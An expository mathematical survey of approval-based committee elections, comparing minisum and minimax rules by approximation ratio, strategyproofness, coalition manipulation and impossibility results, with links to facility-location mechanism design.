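The same construction works for any k. Let each of k candidates have two supporters who approve nobody else, and let one more voter approve 2k + 1 other candidates. (Caragiannis and colleagues use a similar long ballot in an argument about coalitions.) Minisum elects the k candidates with two approvals, which puts the last voter at distance (2k + 1) + k = 3k + 1. A committee of k candidates from the last voter's ballot is at distance k + 1 from everyone, and no committee can be closer to that voter. The ratio is (3k + 1)/(k + 1) = 3 − 2/(k + 1). The ratio stays the same if each of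 the k candidates has two thousand supporters instead of two, so minisum's worst ratio does not depend on the size of the electorate.

Minisum's choice of {a, b} in the five-voter election is not obviously bad. It leaves one voter without an approved winner, while {c, d} would leave four. Those four are still at distance only 3 from {c, d}, because their ballots are short. Much of the factor of 7/3 comes from the length of the fifth voter's ballot.

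### Minimax and the sum of distances

The definitions alone imply that the minimax committee's sum of distances is at most n times the minimum, where n is the number of voters. Let M be the minimax committee, K the minisum committee, and OPT the largest distance from M to any voter. The sum for M is then at most n · OPT. No committee has a smaller maximum distance than M, so OPT is at most the largest distance from K. That distance is one term in the sum for K, so it is at most that sum.

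Minimax can come within a factor of two of this limit. Suppose k is even and n is at least 3. Let n − 1 voters approve the same k candidates, S, and let one voter approve k others, T. Minisum elects S, which is at distance 0 from the majority and 2k from the last voter, for a sum of 2k. Any committee's distances from S and T add up to at least 2k, because S and T differ on 2k candidates. The smallest possible maximum distance is therefore k, and only committees with half their members from S and half from T achieve it. Minimax elects one of these committees, which puts every voter at distance k. The sum is then nk, and the ratio is nk/2k = n/2.

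In a two-seat example from Amanatidis and colleagues, twenty voters approve {a, b} and one approves {c, d}. The minisum committee has a total distance of 4, while a minimax committee is at distance 2 from each of the 21 voters, for a total of 42.

A smaller disagreement can produce an even higher ratio. Suppose n − 1 voters approve the same k candidates, and the last voter approves k − 1 of them and two other candidates. Minisum elects the majority's k candidates, at distance 3 from the last voter. Minimax replaces the one he doesn't approve with one of the two others he does, which puts the committee at distance 1 from him and 2 from everyone else. The maximum distance falls from 3 to 2, while the sum rises from 3 to 2(n − 1) + 1. The ratio of the sums is (2n − 1)/3, which is more than n/2 for any n above 2. With 161 voters, it is 107.

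Depending on how ties are broken, minimax can reach the limit of n. Suppose n − 1 voters approve the same k candidates, and the last voter approves those k and two more. The committee of those k candidates is at distance 2 from the last voter and 0 from everyone else. Replacing one member with one of the two extra candidates puts the committee at distance 2 from every voter. Both committees have a maximum distance of 2, so they tie under minimax, but their sums of distances are 2 and 2n. Breaking ties by minisum would avoid this result, but not the previous two, in which every minimax committee has the same high sum.

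### Why only one of the rules has a fixed guarantee

When OPT is small, all the ballots must be close together, so an efficient committee cannot be very far from any of them. But the sum of distances can be small even when one voter is far away, as long as almost everyone else agrees. Minimax then moves the committee towards that voter, which increases its distance from the other voters' ballots.

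The contrast is partly due to the use of ratios, since in absolute terms the two rules can do equally badly. Minisum can put the worst-off voter up to 2k farther away than necessary, as in the election with the ballot of 2k + 1 names. Minimax can come arbitrarily close to adding 2k to the average voter's distance. Suppose n − 1 voters approve the same k candidates and one voter approves 3k others. The majority's committee is at distance 4k from the last voter. A committee chosen entirely from his list is at distance 2k from everyone, and replacing any of its members with a majority candidate increases his distance by 2. Minimax therefore chooses all k members from his list, which puts every other voter at distance 2k instead of 0.

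So a loss of the same size per person can fall on one voter under minisum and on all voters but one under minimax. The ratio for the sum reflects this difference, because the majority's total loss grows with n while the minimum sum stays at 4k.

The difference persists for objectives between the two. One such family judges a committee by the average of its c largest distances, so that c = 1 gives the minimax objective and c = n is equivalent to the minisum objective. Amanatidis and colleagues prove that minisum's ratio is at most the smaller of 3 and n/c. Minimax's ratio is at most c, by the same reasoning as for the sum, and it can be at least c/2, as in the election with S and T. With 161 voters and c = 16, roughly the worst-off tenth, minisum's result is always at most three times the optimum, while minimax's can be eight times the optimum.

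### Ordinary elections

These worst cases require unusual ballots. The total distance under minimax is at most n · OPT, so the ratio of that total to the minisum total is at most OPT divided by the average distance under minisum. This ratio can be large only if the average voter agrees almost completely with the minisum committee while even the minimax committee is far from some voter.

The Game Theory Society's voters agreed much less closely. Their 1,574 approvals and the published scores imply that their average distance from the minisum council was between about 8 and 10.4. OPT was 14, so the sum under plain minimax is at most about 1.75 times the minimum. For the proximity-weighted council in the 2007 paper, the published approval totals imply a sum between 4 and 31 percent above the minimum. The n/2 example would give a factor of about 80 with 161 voters.

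Minisum's ratio for the largest distance is also modest in simulations by LeGrand and his coauthors, averaging at most about 1.21. An earlier version of that work, by LeGrand, Markakis and Mehta in *Approval Voting*, reports that minisum's highest ratio was 1.69 in 5,000 elections with 50 random voters, 24 candidates and 12 seats.

Since even the worst committee has a low ratio when OPT is close to m, LeGrand and his coauthors also used a scale on which the minimax committee scores 100 percent and the worst possible committee scores 0. Minisum averaged between 69 and 77 percent in the simulations and scored 70 percent for the Game Theory Society. In later simulations by LeGrand and colleagues with 800 random voters, even the worst possible committee's ratio never exceeded 1.43. A large random electorate includes ballots far from every committee, so the choice of committee makes little difference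 to the maximum distance.

*What Voting Rules Actually Do* (Caiata, Armstrong and Larson, 2025) compares the committees that the rules choose, but not the committees' total distances from voters. It simulates elections with 50 voters, each approving exactly as many candidates as there are seats, and measures the difference between committees from 0 (identical) to 1 (as little overlap as possible). With seven candidates, minisum and minimax differed by 0.60 on average, compared with 0.71 for a rule that picks committees at random. Minimax chose a committee that was not Pareto-efficient in 27.9 percent of these elections; minisum never did.

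These results reflect the tie-breaking rule as much as minimax itself. A minimax committee can be inefficient only if it ties with another committee, and Caiata and colleagues broke ties by a fixed order of the candidates. Breaking ties by minisum would have prevented the inefficient choices and probably made the two rules agree more often.

The other study, *An Experimental Comparison of Multiwinner Voting Rules on Approval Elections* (Faliszewski, Lackner and colleagues, 2024), compared rules in 6,000 elections with 100 candidates and ten seats. Of these, 1,000 used real ballots from participatory budgeting, in which residents vote on how to spend public money. Minimax's committees were unlike those of every other rule, including minisum.

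Faliszewski and colleagues also checked whether large groups with a shared favourite had any representation. A committee passed if, whenever a tenth of the voters all approved some candidate, at least one of those voters approved a committee member. When voters were divided into parties with separate lists, minimax committees passed in every election and minisum committees in only 8 percent. Accepting a higher sum of distances can therefore gain representation for neglected groups when the electorate is sharply divided. On real participatory-budgeting ballots, however, minisum committees passed in 98 percent of elections and minimax committees in 86 percent.

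## How close to each objective can a strategyproof rule come?

A strategyproof rule can minimize the sum of distances, because minisum does. For the largest distance, no strategyproof rule that is deterministic (always elects the same committee from the same ballots) can guarantee less than twice the optimum. The best known guarantee is minisum's, which is 3 − 2/(k+1) times the optimum for k seats. The two bounds are equal when there is one seat. With more seats there is a gap, which nobody seems to have closed.

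### The sum of distances

Minisum with a fixed priority order of the candidates minimizes the sum and is strategyproof, so its ratio is 1. Its strategyproofness relies on every committee of size k being allowed. Suppose the by-laws require both winners to come from the same department, with a and b in one department and c and d in another. Voter 1 approves {a, c, d} and voter 2 approves {a}. The committees {a, b} and {c, d} tie with two approvals each. If ties go to {a, b}, voter 1 can drop a from her ballot and get {c, d}, which includes two of her candidates instead of one. If ties go to {c, d}, the same lie works if voter 2 approves {a, b} instead of {a}.

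Restrictions of this kind can make the approximation ratio much worse. In their later paper on coalitions, Caragiannis and colleagues describe related work by Meir and colleagues on classification, where several people label the same data points and a rule must pick a classifier from a permitted class. A person's labels correspond to a ballot, and the permitted classifiers to the permitted committees. When the class can be arbitrary, the best ratio that a deterministic strategyproof rule can achieve for the sum grows roughly in proportion to the number of people, n. Choosing a person at random and using the permitted classifier closest to her labels lowers the ratio to 3 − 2/n, and no strategyproof lottery does better.

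### One seat

For the largest distance, Caragiannis and colleagues begin with one seat and two voters, whose ballots are {a1, a2, a3} and {a4, a5, a6}. Suppose a strategyproof rule elects a1. If voter 1 instead approves only a1, the rule must still elect a1, because otherwise she could report {a1, a2, a3} and get her only approved candidate elected.

In this second election, voter 2 approves three losers and not the winner, so his distance is 4. If a4 had won, both voters would have been at distance 2, so the rule's ratio is at least 2. The argument is the same whichever candidate wins the first election. Adding voters who approve nobody doesn't affect it, since they are at distance 1 whoever wins.

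Minisum's guarantee for one seat is also 2, so no strategyproof rule has a better worst case than minisum here.

### Two disjoint ballots and k seats

For k seats, Caragiannis and colleagues start with two voters who approve disjoint sets P_1 and P_2 of 2k candidates each. Let K be the committee that a strategyproof rule elects. Since K has k members, it includes at most k/2 candidates from at least one of the sets. Suppose that set is P_1, and let y ≤ k/2 be the number of its candidates in K.

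1. **Let voter 2 approve exactly the members of K.** The rule must still elect K, because otherwise she could get it by reporting P_2.
2. **Measure voter 1's distance from K.** It is D = 2k + k − 2y = 3k − 2y, which is at least 2k.
3. **Look for a compromise.** Replace t of the winners voter 1 does not approve with t candidates she does approve. Each swap brings the committee 2 closer to her and takes it 2 farther from voter 2, so their distances become D − 2t and 2t.

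The best value of t would be D/4, which would put both voters at distance D/2. Since t must be a whole number, rounding can add up to 1 to the larger distance. The ratio is therefore at least

D / (D/2 + 1) = 2 − 4/(D + 2) ≥ 2 − 2/(k+1)

The last step uses D ≥ 2k, and the proof needs at least 4k candidates. For one seat the formula gives only 1, which is no restriction, so that case needs the direct example.

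### Raising the bound to 2

This bound is below 2 only because of rounding, which a different choice of ballots avoids. The following variant uses the same idea but is not in the paper by Caragiannis and colleagues.

Suppose two voters approve k + 2 candidates each, with fewer than k in common. No committee can then consist entirely of candidates both approve, so at least one voter, say voter 1, disapproves of h ≥ 1 winners. She approves the other k − h winners and h + 2 losers. As before, let voter 2 approve exactly K instead, so that the rule still elects K.

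- **If h is odd,** voter 1's distance from K is h + (h + 2) = 2h + 2. Swapping (h + 1)/2 of the winners she disapproves of for losers she approves would put both voters at distance h + 1.
- **If h is even,** let voter 1 drop two of her approved losers, which leaves k names on her ballot. The new committee can't include more than k − h of the candidates she originally approved, or she would have gained by lying in the previous election. Her distance from it is therefore at least k + k − 2(k − h) = 2h. Starting from K and swapping h/2 winners would put both voters at distance h.

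Either way, the ratio is at least 2. With one seat, h is 1 and the ballots have three names, which gives the example above. In a larger electorate, two groups can replace the two voters, with members changing ballots one at a time. The argument works whenever there are at least k + 5 candidates.

It therefore covers elections with 24 candidates and 12 seats, like the Game Theory Society's. Two ballots of 14 names can share as few as four candidates. A committee of 12 then includes at most eight of one group's candidates, so h is at least 4. So for every strategyproof rule, there is an election of this size in which some voter is at distance 8 or more, although another committee would have halved the largest distance.

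| Seats | Lower bound in Caragiannis and colleagues | Lower bound from the variant | Minisum's guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 (direct example) | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4/3 | 2 | 7/3 |
| 5 | 5/3 | 2 | 8/3 |
| 12 | 1.85 | 2 | 2.85 |
| Very many | approaches 2 | 2 | approaches 3 |

For two seats, the published results give a range of 4/3 to 7/3, and the variant raises the lower end to 2. For large committees, both give a range of 2 to 3.

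No progress on this gap seems to have been published since 2010. The later paper by Caragiannis and colleagues still gives 3 − 2/(k+1) as the ratio that strategyproof rules achieve, and reports no better one.

The earlier election with two seats and ballots {a}, {a}, {b}, {b} and {c, d, e, f, g} shows what a better rule would have to do. The optimum is 3, and any committee without any of the last voter's five candidates leaves him at distance 7. A rule with a ratio below 7/3 must therefore elect at least one of the five, even if a and b have thousands of supporters each. To be strategyproof, it must also prevent a voter who wants only c from getting c elected by padding her ballot with d, e, f and g. These two requirements don't obviously conflict, since the rule could respond to the padded ballot by electing d instead of c, but the same rule would have to meet both in every election.

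### Incentives, not computing time

The lower bounds come from strategyproofness rather than computational difficulty, so they hold even for rules with unlimited computing time. Such a rule must still miss the minimax optimum by a factor of 2 in some elections if it is strategyproof. Without the requirement of strategyproofness, polynomial-time algorithms come within a factor of 1 + ε of the optimum. Minisum, which has the best known guarantee among strategyproof rules, is also easy to compute.

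Byrka and Sornat conclude from the 2010 lower bound that their own approximation scheme cannot be strategyproof. The conclusion holds for ε below (k − 1)/(k + 1) with that bound, and for every ε below 1 with a lower bound of 2.

The faster scheme of Cygan and colleagues is randomized, so a bound for deterministic rules doesn't settle whether it is strategyproof. The three-ballot election from the discussion of manipulation shows that it isn't, at least when ε is below 1/2. The ballots are {a, b}, {b, c} and {b}, there are two seats, and the optimum is 2. Distances are whole numbers, so any committee within a factor of less than 3/2 of the optimum must be optimal. An algorithm that almost always finds such a committee will therefore almost always elect {a, b} or {b, c}, and one of the first two voters gets her favourite at most half the time. That voter can use the same lie as before to make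 her favourite the only optimal committee, and the algorithm will then almost always elect it.

Caragiannis and colleagues point out that the same election shows the linear-programming algorithm is not strategyproof. The lower bound does not show this, because the algorithm's ratio is exactly 2. With honest ballots, b gets the value 1, and a and c can tie at 1/2. If the tie goes to a, voter 2 can report {c}, just as she can under minimax. The value of c then rises to 3/4, while a's is at most 1/2, so b and c win.

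### Placing a facility on a network

Economists and computer scientists have studied a similar problem, in which people report where they live and a rule decides where to build a facility, such as a library, that each person wants as close as possible. In *Approximate Mechanism Design without Money*, Procaccia and Tennenholtz (2013) proposed using the approximation ratio to measure how far a strategyproof rule must fall short of the best outcome when it can't pay people to be honest. The one-seat proof above is adapted from theirs, which first appeared at a conference in 2009.

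In Procaccia and Tennenholtz's simplest case, a rule places one facility on a straight street. Choosing the median location minimizes the sum of distances and is strategyproof, so it corresponds to minisum. Choosing the midpoint between the two outermost people minimizes the largest distance, but they can manipulate it. If they live at 0 and 1, the midpoint is 1/2, and the person at 1 can move the facility to her own location by claiming to live at 2. Choosing the leftmost person's location is strategyproof and has an approximation ratio of 2 for the largest distance, and no deterministic strategyproof rule does better. Procaccia and Tennenholtz note that suitable payments would make the midpoint rule truthful, but payments are hardly an option in a committee election.

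*Strategyproof Approximation of the Minimax on Networks* (Alon, Feldman and colleagues, 2010) extends this to any network of roads or cables. A dictatorship, which builds at one fixed person's location, has a ratio of at most 2, because no two people live more than 2 · OPT apart. No deterministic strategyproof rule can improve on this, because a short stretch of any road is a straight line. The upper and lower bounds therefore match, unlike those for committees.

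Minimax for committees is also a location problem, on the cube whose corners are the possible sets of candidates. Caragiannis and colleagues point out that, unlike in the usual location problem, the facility can only be at a corner with exactly k ones, and a voter may have several favourites among those corners. With two seats, a voter who approves five candidates has ten favourite committees, all at distance 3 from her ballot.

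A dictatorship has a weaker guarantee in an election than on a network. The dictator's own distance is zero on a network but can be as large as OPT in an election, so a k-completion has a guarantee of 3 instead of 2. LeGrand and colleagues observe that the guarantee is 2 if the committee can have any size. The extra uncertainty for committees thus comes from ballots that approve more or fewer candidates than the committee has seats.

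Committees also allow strategyproof rules other than dictatorships, unlike some networks. *Strategy-proof Location on a Network* (Schummer and Vohra, 2001) characterizes the strategyproof rules that can choose every location. These rules are generalizations of the median on a network without loops, but only dictatorships qualify on a single loop. The cube of committees contains many loops, since the four possible committees from two candidates already form a square. Yet without a size limit, a majority vote on each candidate is strategyproof and is not a dictatorship.

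The two results are compatible because Schummer and Vohra allow people and facilities to be anywhere along a road, while ballots and committees can only be at the corners. Dokow, Feldman and colleagues confirm in *Mechanism Design on Discrete Lines and Cycles* that this difference matters. On large enough loops of separate points, strategyproof rules are close to dictatorial, but everyone can affect the outcome.

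### Lotteries

For a facility on a street, a lottery improves the guarantee. Procaccia and Tennenholtz choose the leftmost and rightmost people's locations with probability 1/4 each, and the midpoint with probability 1/2. The expected largest distance is 3/2 times the optimum, which is the best ratio any strategyproof lottery can achieve. A person can change the outcome by pretending to live beyond one end of the street. This moves that end away from her and may move the midpoint half as far towards her. The midpoint is twice as likely to be chosen as that end, so on average she gains nothing.

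How much a lottery helps depends on the shape of the network. Alon and colleagues also achieve 3/2 on a circle. If everyone lives on one half of the circle, their rule uses the lottery for a street. Otherwise, it picks a random point on the circle, finds the nearest point on either side that is directly opposite someone's home, and builds midway between the two. On networks without loops, their lottery achieves 2 − 2/(n + 2), and they prove that on some of these networks no strategyproof lottery stays below 2 by a fixed margin as the number of people grows.

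For committees, there appear to be no published bounds on how well a strategyproof lottery can do on the largest distance. The network results do not carry over directly. On a network without loops, Alon and colleagues choose each person's location with probability 1/(n + 2) and the optimal location with probability 2/(n + 2). This is strategyproof because misreporting one's location by a distance r brings the optimal location closer by at most r/2. In the three-ballot election, dropping b changes voter 2's ballot by a distance of only 1, but it can bring the minimax committee closer to her true ballot by 2, which is four times the corresponding limit of 1/2.

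Suppose two voters are filling one seat, and a coin toss decides who goes first. The first voter narrows the field to the candidates she likes best, and the second chooses from those. Neither can gain by lying. If they approve a common candidate, or if one of them approves nobody, the result is optimal. Otherwise, electing someone from the longer ballot is optimal, and electing someone from the shorter ballot at most doubles the largest distance. The expected ratio is therefore at most 3/2, compared with 2 for any deterministic strategyproof rule.

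However, no strategyproof lottery can always be optimal. Suppose there are six candidates and two voters, who approve {a1, a2, a3} and {a4, a5, a6}. Some candidate, say a1, must win with probability at least 1/6. If voter 1 instead approves only a1, strategyproofness requires that a1 still win with probability at least 1/6. When a1 wins, the largest distance is 4, while the optimum is 2, so the expected ratio is at least 7/6.

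The coin toss also loses most of its advantage in a large electorate. Suppose the rule puts n voters in a random order, n − 1 of them approve only a, and one approves {b, c, d}. The rule elects a unless the voter who approves {b, c, d} comes first, so the expected ratio is 2 − 1/n, or about 1.99 with 161 voters.

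## Can any rule resist coalitions of voters?

A coalition can manipulate minisum even though no single voter can. Rules that let one voter decide prevent deals from which every participant gains. But except in very small elections, a rule that always elects a committee when every voter asks for it cannot prevent deals in which some participants gain and none loses.

### Two standards

A rule is weakly group-strategyproof if no coalition can misreport so that every member gets a committee strictly closer to her true ballot. It is strongly group-strategyproof if no coalition can misreport so that at least one member gains and no member loses. The strong standard rules out more manipulations because it also covers a voter who lies only to help someone else. Either standard implies ordinary strategyproofness, since a coalition can have one member.

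Barberà, Berga and Moreno (2010), in *Group strategy-proof social choice functions with binary ranges and arbitrary domains*, point out that the two standards coincide if voters are never indifferent between outcomes. The difference between the standards is important in committee elections because voters there are often indifferent. With 24 candidates and 12 seats, a voter who approves only one candidate is equally happy with any of the 1.35 million councils that include that candidate.

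### Vote trading under minisum

Suppose there are two seats, the ballots are {a}, {b} and {x, y}, and ties are broken in the order x, y, a, b. Each candidate has one approval, so minisum elects {x, y}, which is at distance 3 from each of the first two ballots. If the first two voters both report {a, b} instead, a and b have two approvals each and win. The new committee is at distance 1 from each of their true ballots. Both voters gain, so minisum is not even weakly group-strategyproof.

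Coalitions of voters can manipulate any rule that always minimizes the sum of distances, however it breaks ties. If two voters approve {a}, two approve {b} and three approve {x, y}, minisum elects {x, y} without a tie. If the first four voters all report {a, b} instead, a and b win with four approvals each, and all four voters gain.

An extra approval for b never helps the voter who wants a, so no voter can manipulate minisum alone. But here it does her no harm and helps her partner, who approves a in return. Such deals are hard to enforce with a secret ballot. In the three-voter example, if the first voter breaks her promise and reports {a}, the winners are a and x, so she still gets a but her partner does not get b.

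With a single seat, voters cannot trade support across seats, and minisum is weakly group-strategyproof. Suppose a coalition changes the winner from w to c by misreporting, and every member gains. Then every member approves c and not w. Their honest ballots already support c over w as strongly as possible, so false ballots cannot help c overtake w.

Caragiannis and colleagues relate the gap between individual and group manipulation to voters who can have several favourite committees. This can't be the whole explanation, because the gap also exists when committee size is unlimited and each voter's only favourite is her own ballot. For that setting, Aradhye and Peters (2024), in *Group strategy-proof rules in multidimensional binary domains*, prove that a majority vote on each candidate is weakly group-strategyproof only if there are at most three voters or at most two candidates. Suppose five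 voters cast 110, 101, 011, 000 and 000. Each candidate has two approvals out of five, so no candidate wins, and the first three voters are each at distance 2 from the outcome. If those three all report 111, every candidate wins, and the distance from each of their true ballots to the outcome falls to 1.

### Letting one voter decide

A rule that elects a k-completion of one voter's ballot is weakly group-strategyproof if a fixed order decides which candidates to add or remove. A coalition without the chosen voter, the dictator, can't affect the result. A coalition that includes her can't make all its members better off, because the rule already elects a committee as close to her ballot as possible.

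The dictatorial rule is not strongly group-strategyproof, because the dictator may be indifferent between several committees that are equally close to her ballot. Suppose there are two seats, the dictator approves only a, and the fixed order gives the second seat to b. If she reports {a, c} instead, c gets the seat. Her distance from the committee is 1 either way, but the distance for a voter who approves only c falls from 3 to 1.

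A fixed order can also fill the spare seats badly, with candidates nobody approves. Caragiannis and colleagues correct this by consulting the other voters too, in a fixed order. Let z_a(i) be 1 if voter i approves candidate a and 0 if not. The score of candidate a is

sc(a) = Σ_i z_a(i) · 2^(n−i)

and the k candidates with the highest scores win. The first voter's approval is worth 2^(n−1), the second's half as much, and the last voter's 1. Each approval is worth more than all later approvals together, since 8 is more than 4 + 2 + 1, for example. A later voter's view therefore matters only when the earlier voters leave the choice open.

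Equivalently, the rule starts with all committees of size k, keeps those closest to voter 1, then keeps those among them closest to voter 2, and so on. This procedure, called serial dictatorship, is Pareto-efficient. If another committee were closer to some voter than the chosen one and no farther from the rest, the rule would have eliminated the chosen committee when it reached the first voter who benefits. By the result on efficient rules, its ratio for the largest distance is at most 3 − 2/(k+1), the same guarantee as minisum's.

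Serial dictatorship is also weakly group-strategyproof. In any coalition, there is one member whom the rule consults first. Everyone before her votes honestly, so the coalition can't change which committees are available when her turn comes. Her honest ballot already secures one of those closest to her preferences, so she cannot gain.

### What a dominant voter costs

In the earlier election with ballots {a, b, e}, {a, b}, {a, b, c, d} and {c, d, e}, the scores of a, b, c, d and e are 14, 14, 3, 3 and 9, so serial dictatorship elects {a, b}, which is at distance 5 from the fourth voter's ballot. Other voter orders can elect {c, d} or a committee that contains e, but never {a, c} or any other minimax committee, because those all require a compromise that no voter would choose when consulted first or second.

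Serial dictatorship does much worse on the sum of distances. Suppose the dictator approves k candidates and all other voters approve k different ones. The rule elects the dictator's candidates, which puts each of the others at distance 2k. Electing the majority's candidates would put only the dictator at distance 2k. The sum is therefore n − 1 times the minimum, or 160 times with 161 voters. Serial dictatorship and minisum share the guarantee of 3 − 2/(k+1) despite this difference, because the guarantee concerns only the worst-off voter.

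Drawing the order of voters by lot would treat everyone equally. The expected sum of distances is then at most 3 − 2/n times the minimum, by the same bound as for choosing a random person's classifier. However, weak group-strategyproofness then holds only once the order is known, because voters can gain by trading votes before the draw. With two seats and ballots {a}, {b} and {x, y}, a wins in three of the six possible orders, and so does b. If the first two voters both report {a, b}, both candidates win whenever either voter comes first, which happens in four of the six orders. Each voter's chance of electing her candidate rises from 1/2 to 2/3.

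### Only two possible ratios

In 2010 Caragiannis and colleagues asked whether any strongly group-strategyproof rule approximates the minimax optimum. They showed that the approximation ratio of any such rule must be either exactly 3 − 2/(k+1) or infinite.

Suppose a rule resists coalitions and has a finite ratio. When all voters approve the same k candidates and nobody else, OPT is zero, so the rule must elect those candidates, which makes it unanimous. The rule must also be Pareto-efficient. If it elected K although another committee K′ was closer to some voter and no farther from the rest, all voters could report K′ and get it by unanimity, helping at least one of them without hurting the others. A Pareto-efficient rule has a ratio of at most 3 − 2/(k+1).

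To see why the ratio cannot be lower, take two seats and seven voters, each of whom approves a different one of the candidates a to g. Suppose the rule elects {a, b}. The voter who approves c is at distance 3, the worst possible distance for her. Now suppose she approves c, d, e, f and g instead:

- **If {a, b} still wins,** she is at distance 7. Electing {c, d} would put every voter within distance 3, so the ratio is at least 7/3.
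- **If the ratio is below 7/3,** the rule must elect at least one of her five candidates. Then, in the original election, she can submit the long ballot at no risk, because none of the winners was hers anyway. At least one voter among the supporters of c to g gains.

With k seats, the same argument uses 3k + 1 voters and a ballot of 2k + 1 names. Caragiannis and colleagues reported that they tried several times, without success, to determine whether a strongly group-strategyproof rule with a finite ratio exists.

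### The impossibility theorem

Caragiannis and colleagues settled most of the question in 2024. They proved that no strongly group-strategyproof rule is unanimous if k is at most m − 2 and there are at least 3(m − k) voters. Every such rule therefore has an infinite approximation ratio for both the largest distance and the sum of distances, because the optimum for each is zero when everyone approves the same k candidates.

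The proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. Under this theorem, only dictatorships are strategyproof when voters rank the candidates and at least three candidates can win. The theorem doesn't apply directly to approval ballots, which only divide the candidates into two groups, but several approval ballots together can represent a ranking.

Suppose a rule is unanimous and strongly group-strategyproof, and therefore Pareto-efficient.

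1. **Split each ranking voter into several approval voters.** The first approves only her top candidate, the second her top two, and so on, up to all but her last.
2. **Add k − 1 dummy candidates whom everyone approves.** Efficiency requires the rule to elect all of them, which leaves one seat for a real candidate.
3. **Treat the winner of that seat as the result of the ranking election.** This defines a single-winner rule for rankings. Every real candidate can win under it, since efficiency requires the rule to elect a candidate whom everyone ranks first.

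The paper illustrates this with two seats, real candidates x, y and z, and one dummy candidate d. A voter who ranks x above y above z becomes two voters with ballots {x, d} and {x, y, d}. A voter who ranks y above z above x becomes two voters with ballots {y, d} and {y, z, d}.

The new rule must be strategyproof. Suppose the voter who ranks y, z, x could improve the result by submitting a false ranking. Her two approval voters could then submit the ballots that represent the false ranking. If the winner changes from x to y, both gain. If it changes from x to z, the voter who approves {y, z, d} gains and the one who approves {y, d} is indifferent. If it changes from z to y, the reverse holds. In every case at least one of them gains and neither loses, which strong group-strategyproofness forbids. Weak group-strategyproofness would not be enough for this step, because one of the two may gain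 nothing.

By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, the new rule has a dictator. Caragiannis and colleagues use three voters who rank four candidates, and suppose that voter 1 is the dictator. They replace each voter with two approval voters, making six in total (1A to 3B), and keep the same candidates. The table shows three elections that differ only in voter 1A's ballot.

| Voter | Dictator ranks x first | Dictator ranks y first | Final election |
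|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | {x, d} | {y, d} | {x, y, d} |
| 1B | {x, y, d} | {x, y, d} | {x, y, d} |
| 2A | {x, d} | {x, d} | {x, d} |
| 2B | {x, y, d} | {x, y, d} | {x, y, d} |
| 3A | {y, d} | {y, d} | {y, d} |
| 3B | {x, y, d} | {x, y, d} | {x, y, d} |
| Winners | {x, d} | {y, d} | {x, d} or {y, d} |

In the final election, voter 1A is indifferent between x and y. If {y, d} wins, she can report {x, d}, which produces the first election and elects x. She stays at distance 1, and voter 2A moves from distance 2 to 0. If {x, d} wins, she can help voter 3A in the same way by reporting {y, d}. Voters can manipulate either result, so no such rule exists.

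The dictator's power causes the contradiction, as it does for k-completion. Voter 1A decides who wins when she has a preference, and she can still use that power to benefit other voters when she is indifferent.

### Two candidates or two voters

The theorem doesn't cover elections with two candidates and one seat, where strongly group-strategyproof rules exist. Manjunath (2012), in *Group strategy-proofness and voting between two alternatives*, proved that with more than two voters, every such rule is either a "constant" rule, which ignores the ballots, or a "consensus" rule. Under a consensus rule, one candidate is the default and loses only if somebody prefers the other candidate and nobody prefers the default. *The character of non-manipulable collective choices between two alternatives* (2022) describes these rules as vetoes.

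Minimax is a consensus rule in this case if a fixed order breaks ties. A voter who approves only the losing candidate is at distance 2, and indifferent voters are always at distance 1. Minimax therefore elects the default candidate unless that would leave a voter at distance 2 and electing the other candidate would not. A coalition can manipulate minisum in this case. If three voters have the ballots {x, y}, {x} and {y} and ties go to x, the first voter, who is indifferent, can report {y} and get y elected, which benefits the third. Minimax is rarely harder to manipulate than minisum, but it is here.

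Caragiannis and colleagues note that serial dictatorship is strongly group-strategyproof when there are only two voters. So is minisum with a fixed priority order, which also treats both voters alike. Neither voter can gain alone, and together they can't improve on an efficient committee without hurting one of them. With three voters, serial dictatorship fails. If there is one seat and the ballots are {a, b}, {a} and {b}, a wins. The first voter, who approves of both candidates, can report {b} and get b elected, which helps the third voter at the second voter's expense.

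### Closing the remaining cases

The proof needs six voters when k is m − 2 and more for smaller committees, such as 36 for 24 candidates and 12 seats. In the first version, Caragiannis and colleagues said six were enough for any committee size the theorem covers. They left open the cases of three, four and five voters, and the case k = m − 1, where only one candidate loses. No later paper seems to have resolved these cases, but two short arguments that are not in the paper resolve them.

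When k = m − 1, reversing every ballot, so that approved candidates become unapproved and vice versa, and swapping winners with losers leaves all distances unchanged. A unanimous, strongly group-strategyproof rule for m − 1 seats could therefore be converted into one for a single seat. With at least three candidates, no such rule exists for a single seat, so none exists for m − 1 seats either.

For three voters, suppose there is one seat, and a rule is unanimous and strongly group-strategyproof, and therefore efficient.

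1. **Compare two candidates at a time.** Suppose one voter approves only a, another approves only b, and the third approves both. The third voter can't change the winner with a different ballot, or she would do so to help the loser's supporter. We can therefore let her approve only a or only b without changing the winner. By making different voters indifferent in turn, we can reach every election in which some voters want only a and the rest only b. The same candidate wins all of them, even with one supporter against two. Say that this candidate beats the other.
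2. **Compare all three.** With ballots {a}, {b} and {c}, the winner must beat both other candidates. If b won although a beats b, the voter who wants c could report {a} and get a elected, at no cost to herself. Suppose the winner is a, and that b beats c.
3. **Find the contradiction.** With ballots {a, c}, {b} and {c}, efficiency rules out a, since c is just as good for the first two voters and better for the third. If b won, the first voter could report {a} and get a. So c must win. But with ballots {c}, {b} and {c}, b wins, and the first voter can report {a, c} to get c elected.

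To extend this to k seats, we can add k − 1 candidates whom everyone approves and as many as necessary whom nobody approves. If there are more voters, we can have them approve only the k − 1 extra candidates, so that they are indifferent about the last seat. Therefore, with at least three voters, at least three candidates and at least one loser, no rule is both unanimous and strongly group-strategyproof.

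### Weaker goals

When the optimum is zero, even a small error makes the approximation ratio infinite. Caragiannis and colleagues point out that their theorem still allows for a rule whose largest distance exceeds the optimum by at most a small fixed amount. A rule that always elects the same committee is strongly group-strategyproof, and its largest distance exceeds the optimum by at most 2k, but this guarantee is too weak to be useful. Whether another strongly group-strategyproof rule can do much better is an open question.

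Another approach is to count only some manipulations. *Obvious group manipulations in voting* (2026) examines those that a coalition can identify as profitable without detailed knowledge of the other ballots, and how large a coalition must be to have one. Its results concern voting rules in general, not minimax or fixed-size approval elections.

### Budgets, classifiers and facilities

The theorem also applies to problems that contain committee elections as a special case. In participatory budgeting, if all projects cost the same and the city can afford exactly k of them, choosing projects is the same as electing a committee. So no rule that always funds as many projects as possible can be both unanimous and strongly group-strategyproof. Caragiannis and colleagues assume that residents may approve more projects than the budget allows, and leave open whether the result holds without this assumption.

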